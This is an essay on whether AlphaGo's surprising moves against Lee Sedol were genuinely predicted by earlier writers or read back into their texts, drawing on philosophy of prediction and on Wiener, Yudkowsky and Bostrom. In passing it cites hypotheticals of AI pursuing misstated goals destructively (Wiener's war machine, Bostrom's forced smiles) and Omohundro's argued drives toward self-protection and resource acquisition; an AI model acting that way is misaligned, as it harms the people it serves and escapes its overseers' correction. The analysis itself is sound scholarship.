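# Was the novelty of AlphaGo's play predicted in advance, or read back as confirmation?

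## What did AlphaGo do that surprised people, and what claim was it said to confirm?

DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company owned by Google, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Several of its moves baffled the professionals commenting on the games. The best known is move 37 of game 2, which looked like an error to some of them, though AlphaGo won that game.

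Writers on AI have since treated those moves as evidence for the older claim that a strong optimizer finds solutions people do not expect. An optimizer is a system that searches among options for one that scores high on some goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written for years about the risks of machines more capable than people, was already interpreting AlphaGo's play this way during the match. AlphaGo did surprise people, but it is much less clear whether anyone had stated the claim definitely enough beforehand for a Go match to confirm it. Judging that takes some knowledge of how the program picked its moves and what happened in Seoul.

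### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by surrounding them and score by surrounding empty space. There are too many possible games for any program to check them all, and strong players rely on a feel for good positions as much as on calculation. Before AlphaGo, computers played Go only as well as amateurs.

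Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the system combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, which are programs with millions of connections adjusted by training. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time (the previous record was 44%). It then improved the network through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself, with a trial-and-error method that reinforces whatever leads to wins. DeepMind used further self-play games to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

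On its turn, AlphaGo tried out many continuations from the current position, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. In each trial, the policy network proposed likely moves, which focused the search on a few promising branches, and the value network scored the position that the trial reached. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best across the trials. The policy network began as a model of what human experts do, so the program started from something close to human expectations. But AlphaGo could still play a move that the policy network rated as unlikely if the trials through it kept coming out well.

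"Best" here meant only the highest chance of winning. Irpan, a researcher who had used the same kind of search in his own work and posted notes after each game, discussed an example from a Go site in which one move wins by a single point 90% of the time and another wins by ten points 80% of the time. AlphaGo plays the first move. Irpan corrected the example by explaining that the program compares only the 90% with the 80% and does not weigh the margins at all. Human players like a comfortable lead because they know their judgment is imprecise. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning will give up points when ahead to make its position safer, which can look sloppy to a human. Okun, reporting from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, China, described professionals remarking on AlphaGo's tendency to play slowly when ahead. The day before, it had let the Chinese champion Ke Jie get within half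 a point.

DeepMind's later programs learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, started with random play and learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero, announced that December, applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. People often conflate these programs when they cite "AlphaGo" as an example of machine originality. The version that played Lee Sedol had first learned from human experts, so its strange moves departed from a human style it had been trained to imitate, whereas AlphaGo Zero was never trained to imitate one.

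### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, 5–0 behind closed doors in October 2015. Lee was a far stronger player and said he was confident. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, noted press reports that Lee lowered his forecast from a 5–0 win to 4–1 after learning how the program worked. At the start of game 1, the English-language commentator Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank), said he would be interested to see a program, eventually less influenced by humans, that "could come up with something that's brand new."

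AlphaGo won that game on 9 March. It played move 37 the next day, about an hour into game 2. Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge, and AlphaGo put a black stone diagonally against it, on the fifth line. Players call this a shoulder hit, a common shape that they normally use closer to the edge. Territory is easiest to enclose in the corners and along the sides, so pressing on a stone from the fifth line seems to let the opponent take a large side without getting anything in return. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between games 2 and 3, records that the move at first looked like a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side.

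Redmond suspected that someone had relayed the move wrongly, and he pointed to a "more normal move" that would have supported Black's stones at the lower right. He told viewers that AlphaGo's choice was "a very strange move" and that he did not know whether it was good or bad, according to the Daily Herald's *What AlphaGo's sly move says about machine creativity*. His fellow broadcaster thought it was a mistake. Lee left his chair while his clock ran, and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. He felt he had to defend higher up rather than take the side that the move seemed to offer him. In the closing phase, Black pushed Lee's stones on the right back towards the edge.

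By evening the tone had changed, and Redmond said he was very impressed by the "innovative and adventurous, dangerous looking moves" that AlphaGo had made work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that around the middle of the game AlphaGo's running estimate of its chances was favourable, while the commentators were doubtful and "the team wasn't very confident."

It is debatable how much move 37 contributed to the win. Google DeepMind's current page about the program, *AlphaGo*, calls the move pivotal and says it "upended centuries of traditional wisdom." The blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* was more guarded. It said that the move did not win the game by itself, and that one expert commentary had Lee ahead at several later points, before he stumbled under time pressure. Lee recalled never feeling ahead, and AlphaGo reportedly estimated that it held a steady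 advantage over the same stretch. The blog post also asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the human commentators' verdicts, a question that had no good answer in March 2016.

AlphaGo won game 3 and the match. In game 4, on 13 March, it held a strong position for the first half, and then Lee wedged a white stone into Black's formation at move 78. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running log of the match, recorded that commentators thought the move brilliant and that AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called Lee's move "God's Move." Yet Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reported that within a day Redmond had studied the game carefully and concluded that the wedge did not actually work; it won because AlphaGo answered it wrongly.

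By about move 87, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances had dropped, and it began to play moves so poor that Irpan, who had played about ten games of Go, could see something was wrong with one of them. In the explanation he trusted most, the search had not explored the line Lee chose. The rule that makes AlphaGo play cautiously when ahead then led it to play wildly because it was behind. When nearly every continuation loses, the ones that still show some chance of winning are those in which the opponent blunders. The program therefore gambles on blunders that a professional will never make, and each failed gamble worsens its position. Irpan thought this explanation likely but did not expect anyone to prove it, because so many opaque calculations go into a single move.

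At the press conference, a journalist said that experts had found these moves senseless but still hesitated to call them mistakes. They had reason to hesitate after game 2. AlphaGo then won game 5, a close game of 280 moves, to take the match 4–1.

### What the moves were supposed to show

After the match, Google wrote that AlphaGo could find solutions that people "have been trained not to play or would not consider", and that the technology behind it might therefore find solutions that people overlook in other fields. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78. Hassabis had already paired the two moves in a tweet on the day of game 4, which IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016) reproduced. The pairing is a little awkward for Google's general lesson, since one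 of the two great surprises of the match came from a human.

Google's wording also conflates two cases. Players may know a move and reject it because they have learned not to make it, or they may never consider it. In a third case, people may see the move on the board and still be unable to tell that it is good. The claim about optimizers means something different in each case, so the cases need separate names.

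A move is *unpredicted* here if it is not the one people would have picked. A stronger version of AlphaGo, which played online under the name Master, made such a move against the Chinese professional Gu Zihao. In the American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series, Game 36* (2017), Redmond singled out an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from two edges cross, as the most shocking move. Every serious player knows that invasion, but people would have picked another move because the usual teaching was to save it for later. Playing it early gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre.

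An *unconsidered* move is one that was not among the candidates people were weighing. Move 37 is the natural example, since Redmond first thought it was a transmission error and had in mind a different move, three points away on the same line. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody had asked the commentators to write down their candidate moves before AlphaGo played. A shoulder hit is a familiar idea, even if the fifth line is an odd place for it, so some professional may well have looked at the point briefly and dismissed it.

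A move is *unrecognised* if people do not see that it is good even after it has been played. Late in game 2 AlphaGo gave up some points for free, and many commentators called the move a mistake. Irpan argued that same day that the move was sound, because losing those points for certain was better than fighting over them and perhaps losing more. If he was right, the move was unrecognised even by experts. Move 37 was also unrecognised for a while. One commenter on *What was so great about Move 37*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the broadcasters first calling it a "misclick", then failing to understand it, and finally accepting it grudgingly as the game went on.

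Some of these grades are much harder for an optimizer to reach than others. Strong human players often make moves their opponents didn't predict, so a program that did the same would be unremarkable. A program whose good moves experts persistently mistook for blunders would be far more unusual, and it would be very hard to supervise. This grade is also the hardest to establish, because during a game an observer can't tell an unrecognised good move from a bad one, and AlphaGo made a run of bad moves in game 4.

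Later usage has mostly dropped these distinctions. "Move 37" now appears as a term in glossaries. Envisioning's *Move 37* defines it as the shocking, creative move that "signaled AI's capacity for superhuman strategic reasoning", and You On AI's *Move 37* lists it as a concept and describes it as the clearest case of a machine passing a demanding test for creativity. The LessWrong post uses it as a yardstick for other examples of "creative AI behavior", such as new chess strategies found by programs. Lee gave this reading some support. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculates probabilities until he saw the move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative. A person who says today that a system has had its "move 37" could mean any of the three grades, but usually seems to mean that the machine did something brilliant that nobody expected.

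That looseness makes the claim very easy to confirm. People counted AlphaGo's strange play as evidence for the claim when it won, but looked for a fault in the search when it played strangely and lost game 4. If it had beaten Lee in five games of conventional Go, a defender could have replied that professionals had already found most of the good moves, or that the program was not yet strong enough to go beyond them. Either reply might have been correct, but if every result fits the claim, the match did not test it. It therefore matters whether anyone had said before March 2016 how AlphaGo would have to play for the claim to be wrong.

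## When does a prediction made in advance deserve more credit than an explanation found afterwards?

Looking for statements from before March 2016 only makes sense if their date matters, and philosophers of science have argued about that since the nineteenth century. By the usual definitions, given in Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025), a hypothesis *accommodates* evidence if someone designed it to fit that evidence, and *predicts* evidence that it fits without having been designed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientists to make much of them.

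People began citing move 37 only after they had seen it, which matters a lot if Whewell was right, but not if Mill was.

### Popper, and what a theory forbids

Karl Popper, the best-known defender of prediction, thought it was a weakness that followers of Marx and Freud could account for anything that happened by adjusting the explanation afterwards. He wrote in *What makes a good theory?* that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen". He thought a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a result incompatible with it. His model was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers could measure the angle during an eclipse, and a clearly different result would have counted against Einstein.

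The prediction "A strong program will surprise you" rules out very little, since a single odd move in a long match is enough to satisfy it. A prediction that Michael Redmond would not guess any of AlphaGo's first fifty moves would have ruled out far more, and it would almost certainly have failed, because AlphaGo's policy network began as a model of human play.

### Evidence that nobody used to build the theory

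Popper counted a fact as novel only if it was unknown, or expected to turn out otherwise, when the theorist built the theory. Astronomers knew about a drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it, so on a strict reading of Popper's rule, relativity gets no credit for the explanation. Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that even a known fact counts as novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, and he held that Einstein had not used Mercury's drift. Philosophers call this *use-novelty*.

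John Worrall developed the idea with an example from optics. The wave theory of light does not by itself fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can shine the lamp through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the light and dark fringes. The theory "light is a wave, and sodium light has this wavelength" now fits the fringes, but they support it only if there is some independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, that success supports the wave theory itself. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall is concerned with whether the theorist needed the evidence to fill in something the theory had left open, and he explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

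The claim about optimizers leaves open details such as how strong the system must be, in what domain, and how unexpected its solutions will be. Someone can fill these in from the Seoul match and get the statement that a Go program stronger than a champion will make a move that professionals at first take for an error. That statement fits the match perfectly, but on Worrall's account the match supports it only to the extent that the general claim already had support. A later program could still test the statement, provided nobody changes the details again to fit the new result.

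Critics object that use-novelty makes the credit a theory deserves depend on its author's private thoughts. Another problem is practical: a theorist who knows a result may tailor the theory to it without noticing.

### Tests that a false claim would probably fail

Deborah Mayo showed that evidence used to build a hypothesis can still support it, although some philosophers had taken the stronger position that it never can, since the fit was guaranteed. In her example, someone averages the SAT scores of every student in a class and proposes that the result is the class average. The scores used to build this hypothesis also support it about as strongly as evidence can, because a wrong number would not have matched them. Mayo's criterion is *severity*, the extent to which a hypothesis would probably fail a test if it were false.

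Severity also explains when building a hypothesis from the data is suspect. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. An investigator who picked those out and reported them as findings would not have really tested them.

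People who search a Go match for astonishing moves are in a similar position. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every hundred moves by an ordinary top professional is a move the commentators had not considered. Over 500 moves, about what one side plays in five games, the chance of at least one such move is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. A prediction that AlphaGo will make such a move would then almost certainly come true even if AlphaGo were no more original than a human professional. A severe test would need to compare AlphaGo's rate of such moves with the rate for human professionals.

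### The Bayesian reply

On a Bayesian view, all of this is already in the probabilities. Evidence E changes the odds on a hypothesis H according to

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the evidence. The one before it, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false. The formula does not include the date on which someone thought of H. John Maynard Keynes accordingly called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason, rather than the timing, strengthens the hypothesis.

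Colin Howson gave an example, presented here with invented numbers. Two theories each start with a probability of 40%. The rigid theory implies a certain result. The adjustable theory has a parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that result. After the experiment produces the result, supporters of the adjustable theory choose that value. But that version of the theory started with a probability of only 4%, so it is now a tenth as probable as the rigid theory. The difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities, although it looks as if prediction counts for more than accommodation.

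I think this reply is right in principle, but it is hard to apply to a famous event. If we already know E, its probability is 1, and learning it again changes nothing. Howson proposes using the probabilities we would have assigned if we had not known E. Someone judging the optimizer claim today would have to say how likely strange play by AlphaGo seemed before March 2016, with and without assuming the claim. A dated text with a definite forecast gives us part of the answer. Without one, we have to estimate those probabilities when we already know about move 37.

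### Why the date can matter indirectly

Most philosophers who still defend prediction now hold *weak predictivism*, the modest view that advance prediction is a sign of something else that is good about a hypothesis. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) is an early example. In Maher's best-known thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin flips with no apparent pattern, recites the results and adds that flip 100 will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first flip, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. We trust the second person far more about the last flip, because anyone is very unlikely to get 99 flips right by luck, so this person probably has a reliable method.

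Marc Lange pointed out that the advantage nearly vanishes if the flips simply alternate between heads and tails, because then anyone can see the pattern. A single success is also much weaker evidence than 99. If someone did foresee that AlphaGo would play strangely, that would be slight evidence that they reason well about optimizers, and even less if the forecast was easy.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, offer a different reason, which I find the most useful here. Real data contain noise. A theory that fits the data too closely is *overfitted*, meaning it captures the noise as well as the underlying pattern, so it will do worse on new data. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before building a theory that fits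 it. If we know nothing else about the two theories, we have more reason to worry that Annie's is overfitted.

Sometimes we can check directly for overfitting. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data. We take the log-probability of the existing data under the model's best-fitting version and subtract the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line, with two parameters, has a log-probability of −30, and a wiggly curve with ten parameters fits more closely, at −25. The line scores −32 and the curve −35, so we should expect the line to predict better. If we can compute both scores, it no longer matters whether either model was chosen before or after seeing the data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Critics have questioned part of the probability argument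 behind this, but the practical advice seems sound to me.

We can't count the adjustable parameters in a claim like "smarter systems find solutions we would not think of," so we can't compute a penalty for its flexibility. We need other evidence that its supporters haven't reinterpreted it to fit AlphaGo's match. A publication date before the match is such evidence, but the claim must also be definite enough that we would notice if they reinterpreted it afterwards.

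An explanation found afterwards can also have an advantage. Dellsén argues that data a scientist already had when building a theory are less likely to be faked, because there was no theory yet to support. This matters little for AlphaGo, because its games were public.

### Remembering that one expected it

Many people will say they expected AlphaGo to play strangely, and most of them will be sincere. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gives a reason to be cautious about such claims. *Hindsight bias*, a forum post that credits the study to a different 1975 paper, describes the best-known part of the design. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas that had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had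 happened, and a fifth group was told nothing about the result. All five then said what probability they would have given each outcome beforehand.

In Fischhoff's experiments, people who had heard an outcome gave it a higher probability than they otherwise would have, whether the outcome was likely or unlikely and whether or not the report was true. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant to them. In the second experiment, people overestimated what they would have known without hearing the result, and in the third, they overestimated what other people had known without it. They were largely unaware of the effect. PSNet's *Hindsight ? foresight* (2005) gives Fischhoff's name for it, "creeping determinism", which means that an outcome comes to seem inevitable.

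FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the 1975 study of hindsight bias, lists one successful attempt and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias. Seda and colleagues (2025), who had registered their plan in advance, did not reproduce the original result and concluded that the 1975 experiment replicates poorly. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so I still expect it here, but I would not rely on the size of the effect in any one experiment.

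Hindsight bias affects readers as well as people who remember the match. Anyone who reads an old essay on machine intelligence today knows what AlphaGo did, so sentences that seem to describe move 37 will stand out, and the author will seem to have known more than they wrote. The bias can also lead readers to give too little credit to someone who did predict AlphaGo's style, because that style now seems obvious. Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it, so it is safer to rely only on what people wrote at the time, not on what they remember.

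### A scheme from 2014

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied that rule to five famous cases. They finished the paper in May 2014, nearly two years before the Seoul match, so they cannot have fitted their standards to it. They were not complete outsiders, though, since they thank the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, for its support. They also count critics' failure to refute warnings about dangerous AI as some evidence for those warnings, which is a softer standard than they use elsewhere.

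They treat any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as a date by which a machine will pass some test;
- scenarios, which say what will follow if certain conditions hold;
- plans, which say that a certain approach will succeed;
- "issues and metastatements", which are general claims about AI or about problems with building it.

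The optimizer claim is of the last type. Armstrong and colleagues also ask whether a prediction rests on a causal model, an extrapolated trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. Then they look for hidden assumptions and extract the most reasonable version of the claim that could turn out false. This version can be much weaker than the claim first sounded. For example, one author had argued that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out very little about the future.

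The closest case to this one that Armstrong and colleagues discuss is Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems of almost any design would develop certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. They split this into a claim that such systems *could* develop the drives, which they consider nearly certain, and a claim that such systems very likely *would*, which needs several further assumptions. The optimizer claim splits in the same way. Hardly anything could refute "a strong optimizer could find a solution nobody expects", and only the "would" version is a definite prediction about how AlphaGo should play.

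Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, published in a 1999 book, show why forecasters should not mark their own work. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. Of 531 judgements, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were impossible to classify. In assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The volunteers' instructions stressed that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight. An old remark about clever machines can impress us now even if it would not have helped a Go player in 2015 know what to expect.

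### Questions to ask of a dated statement

Put together, these arguments suggest five questions for any statement from before the match.

1. **Which system is it about?** A claim about a mind far beyond any human may not cover a program that beat one champion at one game.
2. **Which setting?** Go has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board. A claim about machines acting in the wider world may not apply to it.
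3. **What should we observe?** The author might mean unpredicted, unconsidered or unrecognised moves, and should say who has to be surprised.
4. **How often?** "At least once" is almost impossible to fail over hundreds of moves. "More often than a top professional does it" could fail.
5. **What would count against it?** The statement should rule out some result that AlphaGo could have produced.

Lee's forecast of a clear win does well on these questions. He named the opponent, the match and the score, and he was plainly wrong. Redmond's remark before game 1 about seeing something "brand new" sounds prophetic now, but it does badly because he did not say what the program would play or how often. If AlphaGo had played five ordinary games, nobody would have said he was wrong.

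## What had been written before 2016 about machines finding solutions people would not expect?

Lee and Redmond were talking about a match that was about to begin, but the claim that optimizers find solutions people would not expect is much older than AlphaGo. The texts people cite for it go back at least to 1960. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses three of them as epigraphs: a 1960 line by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, one by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and a 2008 line by Yudkowsky. In their original contexts, the three lines are about different machines surprising different people, though read together after AlphaGo they look like one forecast repeated for half a century.

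### Wiener's learning machines

Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of them that people did not put in. He thought this belief was dangerous as well as wrong, because people who held it often assumed they could step in at any time and change what a machine was doing.

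Wiener's evidence came from IBM's programs for playing checkers (draughts). The simplest game programs give fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. They then play whichever move has the highest total, and opponents find them rigid. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and works out which weights would best have matched the wins and losses. It continues with the new weights, so a trick that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could clearly outplay its programmer. He reported that opponents found such programs original in their tactics, which "may be quite unforeseen", and even in how they weighted their strategy.

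Wiener was reporting on existing machines, but his argument extends to other games. He made an exception for games like tic-tac-toe, where a player can consider every possibility and there is a complete theory of how to play. He thought chess, checkers, war and business had no such theory. They are *rich domains*, settings too complicated for the observer to know the best play in advance. Go is one too, although it was not among his examples.

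Wiener's claim therefore fits AlphaGo in both system and setting, since AlphaGo was a learning program playing a game without a complete theory. He based the claim on checkers, so a Go match was new evidence that could in principle support it.

Wiener's prediction is weaker on what we should observe. He described a machine surprising its programmers and opponents, and the programmers were weaker players than the machine. None of AlphaGo's programmers could play at its level either, so they could hardly have foreseen its tactics. It is much more remarkable that AlphaGo surprised a professional like Redmond, and Wiener did not discuss whether a machine would surprise such experts. He also wrote "may be" and did not say how often this would happen. AlphaGo could have played five games of textbook Go and still used tactics its programmers had not foreseen.

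Wiener also granted that people may eventually be able to work out what any machine they build is doing. But he said this could take much longer than the machine needs to finish its task, in which case a warning would come too late. This is the closest the 1960 article comes to discussing unrecognised moves. The commentators took until the evening to come round to move 37, which fits his claim. However, Wiener set no limit on the delay, so a move that still baffled everyone today would fit equally well.

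He was mostly worried about machines outside games. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped. A machine that learned to fight from war games could win "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country it was supposed to defend. In both cases, someone has given the machine the wrong goal. AlphaGo was built to win, which was what DeepMind wanted, so the match did not test this part of the article.

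Wiener was more cautious than his later reputation suggests. Friends of his expected master-level chess programs within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make such a prediction because he was not a chess expert. He also reported that the checkers programs finished won games clumsily because they used the same strategy at every stage. He did not assume, then, that a learning program's odd moves must be good.

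### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.

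Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that a program could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. The program started with only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose importance was unknown. Samuel therefore cannot have meant that a programmer foresees every move. He and Wiener agreed about what had happened in the games but disagreed about whether to call it originality and whether it should worry anyone.

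AlphaGo did not settle the argument in Wiener's favour, because Samuel was not forecasting that programs would play conventional moves, however "put in" is read. If the phrase covers everything that follows from a program and its training, then DeepMind put in move 37, and no game could disprove Samuel's claim. The claim was already false of his own checkers program if "put in" covers only what the programmer had in mind.

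The argument predates 1960. Ada Lovelace had objected in the nineteenth century that computing machines cannot originate anything, and Alan Turing replied to her in a 1950 paper. His first answer was that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that this was largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. Delacroix (2021) notes that Turing offered learning machines as another answer towards the end of the paper. Like Turing, commentators may be surprised simply because they did not think for long enough.

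In a 1952 paper, Wiener was fairly relaxed about machines, because he thought they were far less complex than brains and endangered people only by embodying human stupidity. By 1960 he was much less relaxed, and he cited checkers programs that learned as evidence. Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on the 1952 paper. He thought Wiener had underestimated computers in 1952, and that Wiener's later fears about automation had proved "largely unjustified."

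### From Vinge's abandoned story to Yudkowsky's chess games

Vinge's line comes from a note in a collection of his stories. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the note at length. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its pages on AI.) Vinge recalled trying to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down once there are minds greater than ours. Taken literally, this would mean we could not predict anything about how such minds would act, including that their moves would look strange.

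Yudkowsky thought people could know quite a lot about a player who outclasses them. In his blog post "Expected Creative Surprises", published on 24 October 2008 according to the later forum post *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, he imagined playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky was a very weak player who averaged perhaps two games a year, so he could not predict exactly where Kasparov would move. If he could, he would be at least as good as Kasparov. He later called this idea *Vinge's principle*.

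Yudkowsky could still predict that Kasparov would win, and he could say which moves were more likely. Kasparov was more likely to open by moving his king's pawn two squares than by moving the pawn in front of his king's knight. He would not let Yudkowsky checkmate him immediately. He would probably not leave his queen where Yudkowsky could take it, but Yudkowsky was less sure of this, because a strong player may have a reason for giving up the queen that a weak player does not see.

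The queen sacrifice is the nearest thing in the post to move 37, because it looks like a blunder and turns out to be good. But human players were sacrificing queens long before there were computers, and the strong player in the example is himself human. By this standard, any game in which a Go professional baffled an amateur would have supported the claim about as well as AlphaGo did. In Seoul a program baffled professionals, which was new, but Yudkowsky does not say in the post how often that should happen or how large the gap in skill must be. Readers who know about AlphaGo may also notice that he illustrates total ignorance with a position that has 37 legal moves, a coincidence that shows how easy it is to find apparent predictions in an old text.

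One claim in the post could be tested on individual moves. Yudkowsky wrote that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. A random player's moves would also surprise him, but they would make him expect to win. So if observers wrote down their expectations during a game, a stronger player's surprising moves should usually leave that player better placed than the observers had thought. In the match, move 37 surprised people and AlphaGo won that game, but its moves from about move 87 of game 4 also surprised people, and it lost. A fair test would need many more moves, chosen without looking at who won.

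The next day, in *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considered what evidence could bear on such a belief. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky knows too little chess to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict individual moves, but it does lead him to expect that Kasparov will have won by the final position. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief. He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city, where he can predict that they will arrive but cannot predict any of the turns.

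On this account, the results in Seoul tested the belief that AlphaGo was the better player, but its individual moves did not. The prediction would have been just as correct if AlphaGo had won 4–1 with textbook moves. Making the prediction also required believing beforehand that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, which was the main doubt before the match. The 2008 posts could not help anyone judge this, and Lee himself expected to win comfortably.

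Some commenters on the post doubted that it was remarkable to know the outcome without knowing the steps. One pointed out that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, although everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole. Another used a thermostat as an example: we cannot tell when it will switch the heating on, but we can predict the temperature of the room. A third commenter replied that someone who knows the odds of every bounce can work out that the pinball will reach the bottom, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because we also have to know that he is trying to. That seems right, but the pinball shows that unpredictable steps towards a predictable end are common and do not by themselves indicate an inventive mind.

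### Bostrom on goals and on Go

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed both unexpected solutions and Go in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but in separate places.

In the opening chapter of Superintelligence, which surveys how well programs played various games, Bostrom described Go programs as very strong amateurs that had been improving by about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. This is more specific than anything Wiener or Yudkowsky had written about games, because it names a game, an opponent and a rough date. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years after the book came out, so programs improved faster than the trend Bostrom relied on. He predicted only how strong the programs would be, not what their moves would look like.

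Later in the book, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might satisfy its goal in a way its makers never intended. If they told it to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. This is the same kind of failure as Wiener's bottle factory. Bostrom was mainly concerned with a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, which AlphaGo was not. The failure also depends on a difference between the stated goal and what people want, whereas a Go program that wins with unexpected moves has still done what its makers wanted.

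Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to move 37. Researchers had used a search process modelled on evolution to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that seemed essential. When they inspected the result, they first concluded that it should not work. It was using the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. This solution was unrecognised, in the sense used here, and Bostrom described it in print before AlphaGo played a professional. But the search process found it by trying physical effects the researchers had not considered, not by being smarter than they were. The example gives no reason to expect the same in Go, where both players can see everything on the board.

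Bostrom mostly discusses what such systems might do, so Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between "could" and "would" applies to him too. If AlphaGo had played five conventional games in Seoul, that would not have contradicted him.

### Dating the Arbital pages

Yudkowsky developed his 2008 ideas further on Arbital and later used several of the site's terms in his comments on AlphaGo. Writers could revise Arbital pages at any time, so a page that seems to anticipate the match may contain text added afterwards.

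In an archived copy, Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* is dated 1 July 2015, with a last update on 16 December 2015. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui that October, but DeepMind did not announce this until January 2016, so Yudkowsky cannot have fitted the text to AlphaGo unless he had inside knowledge.

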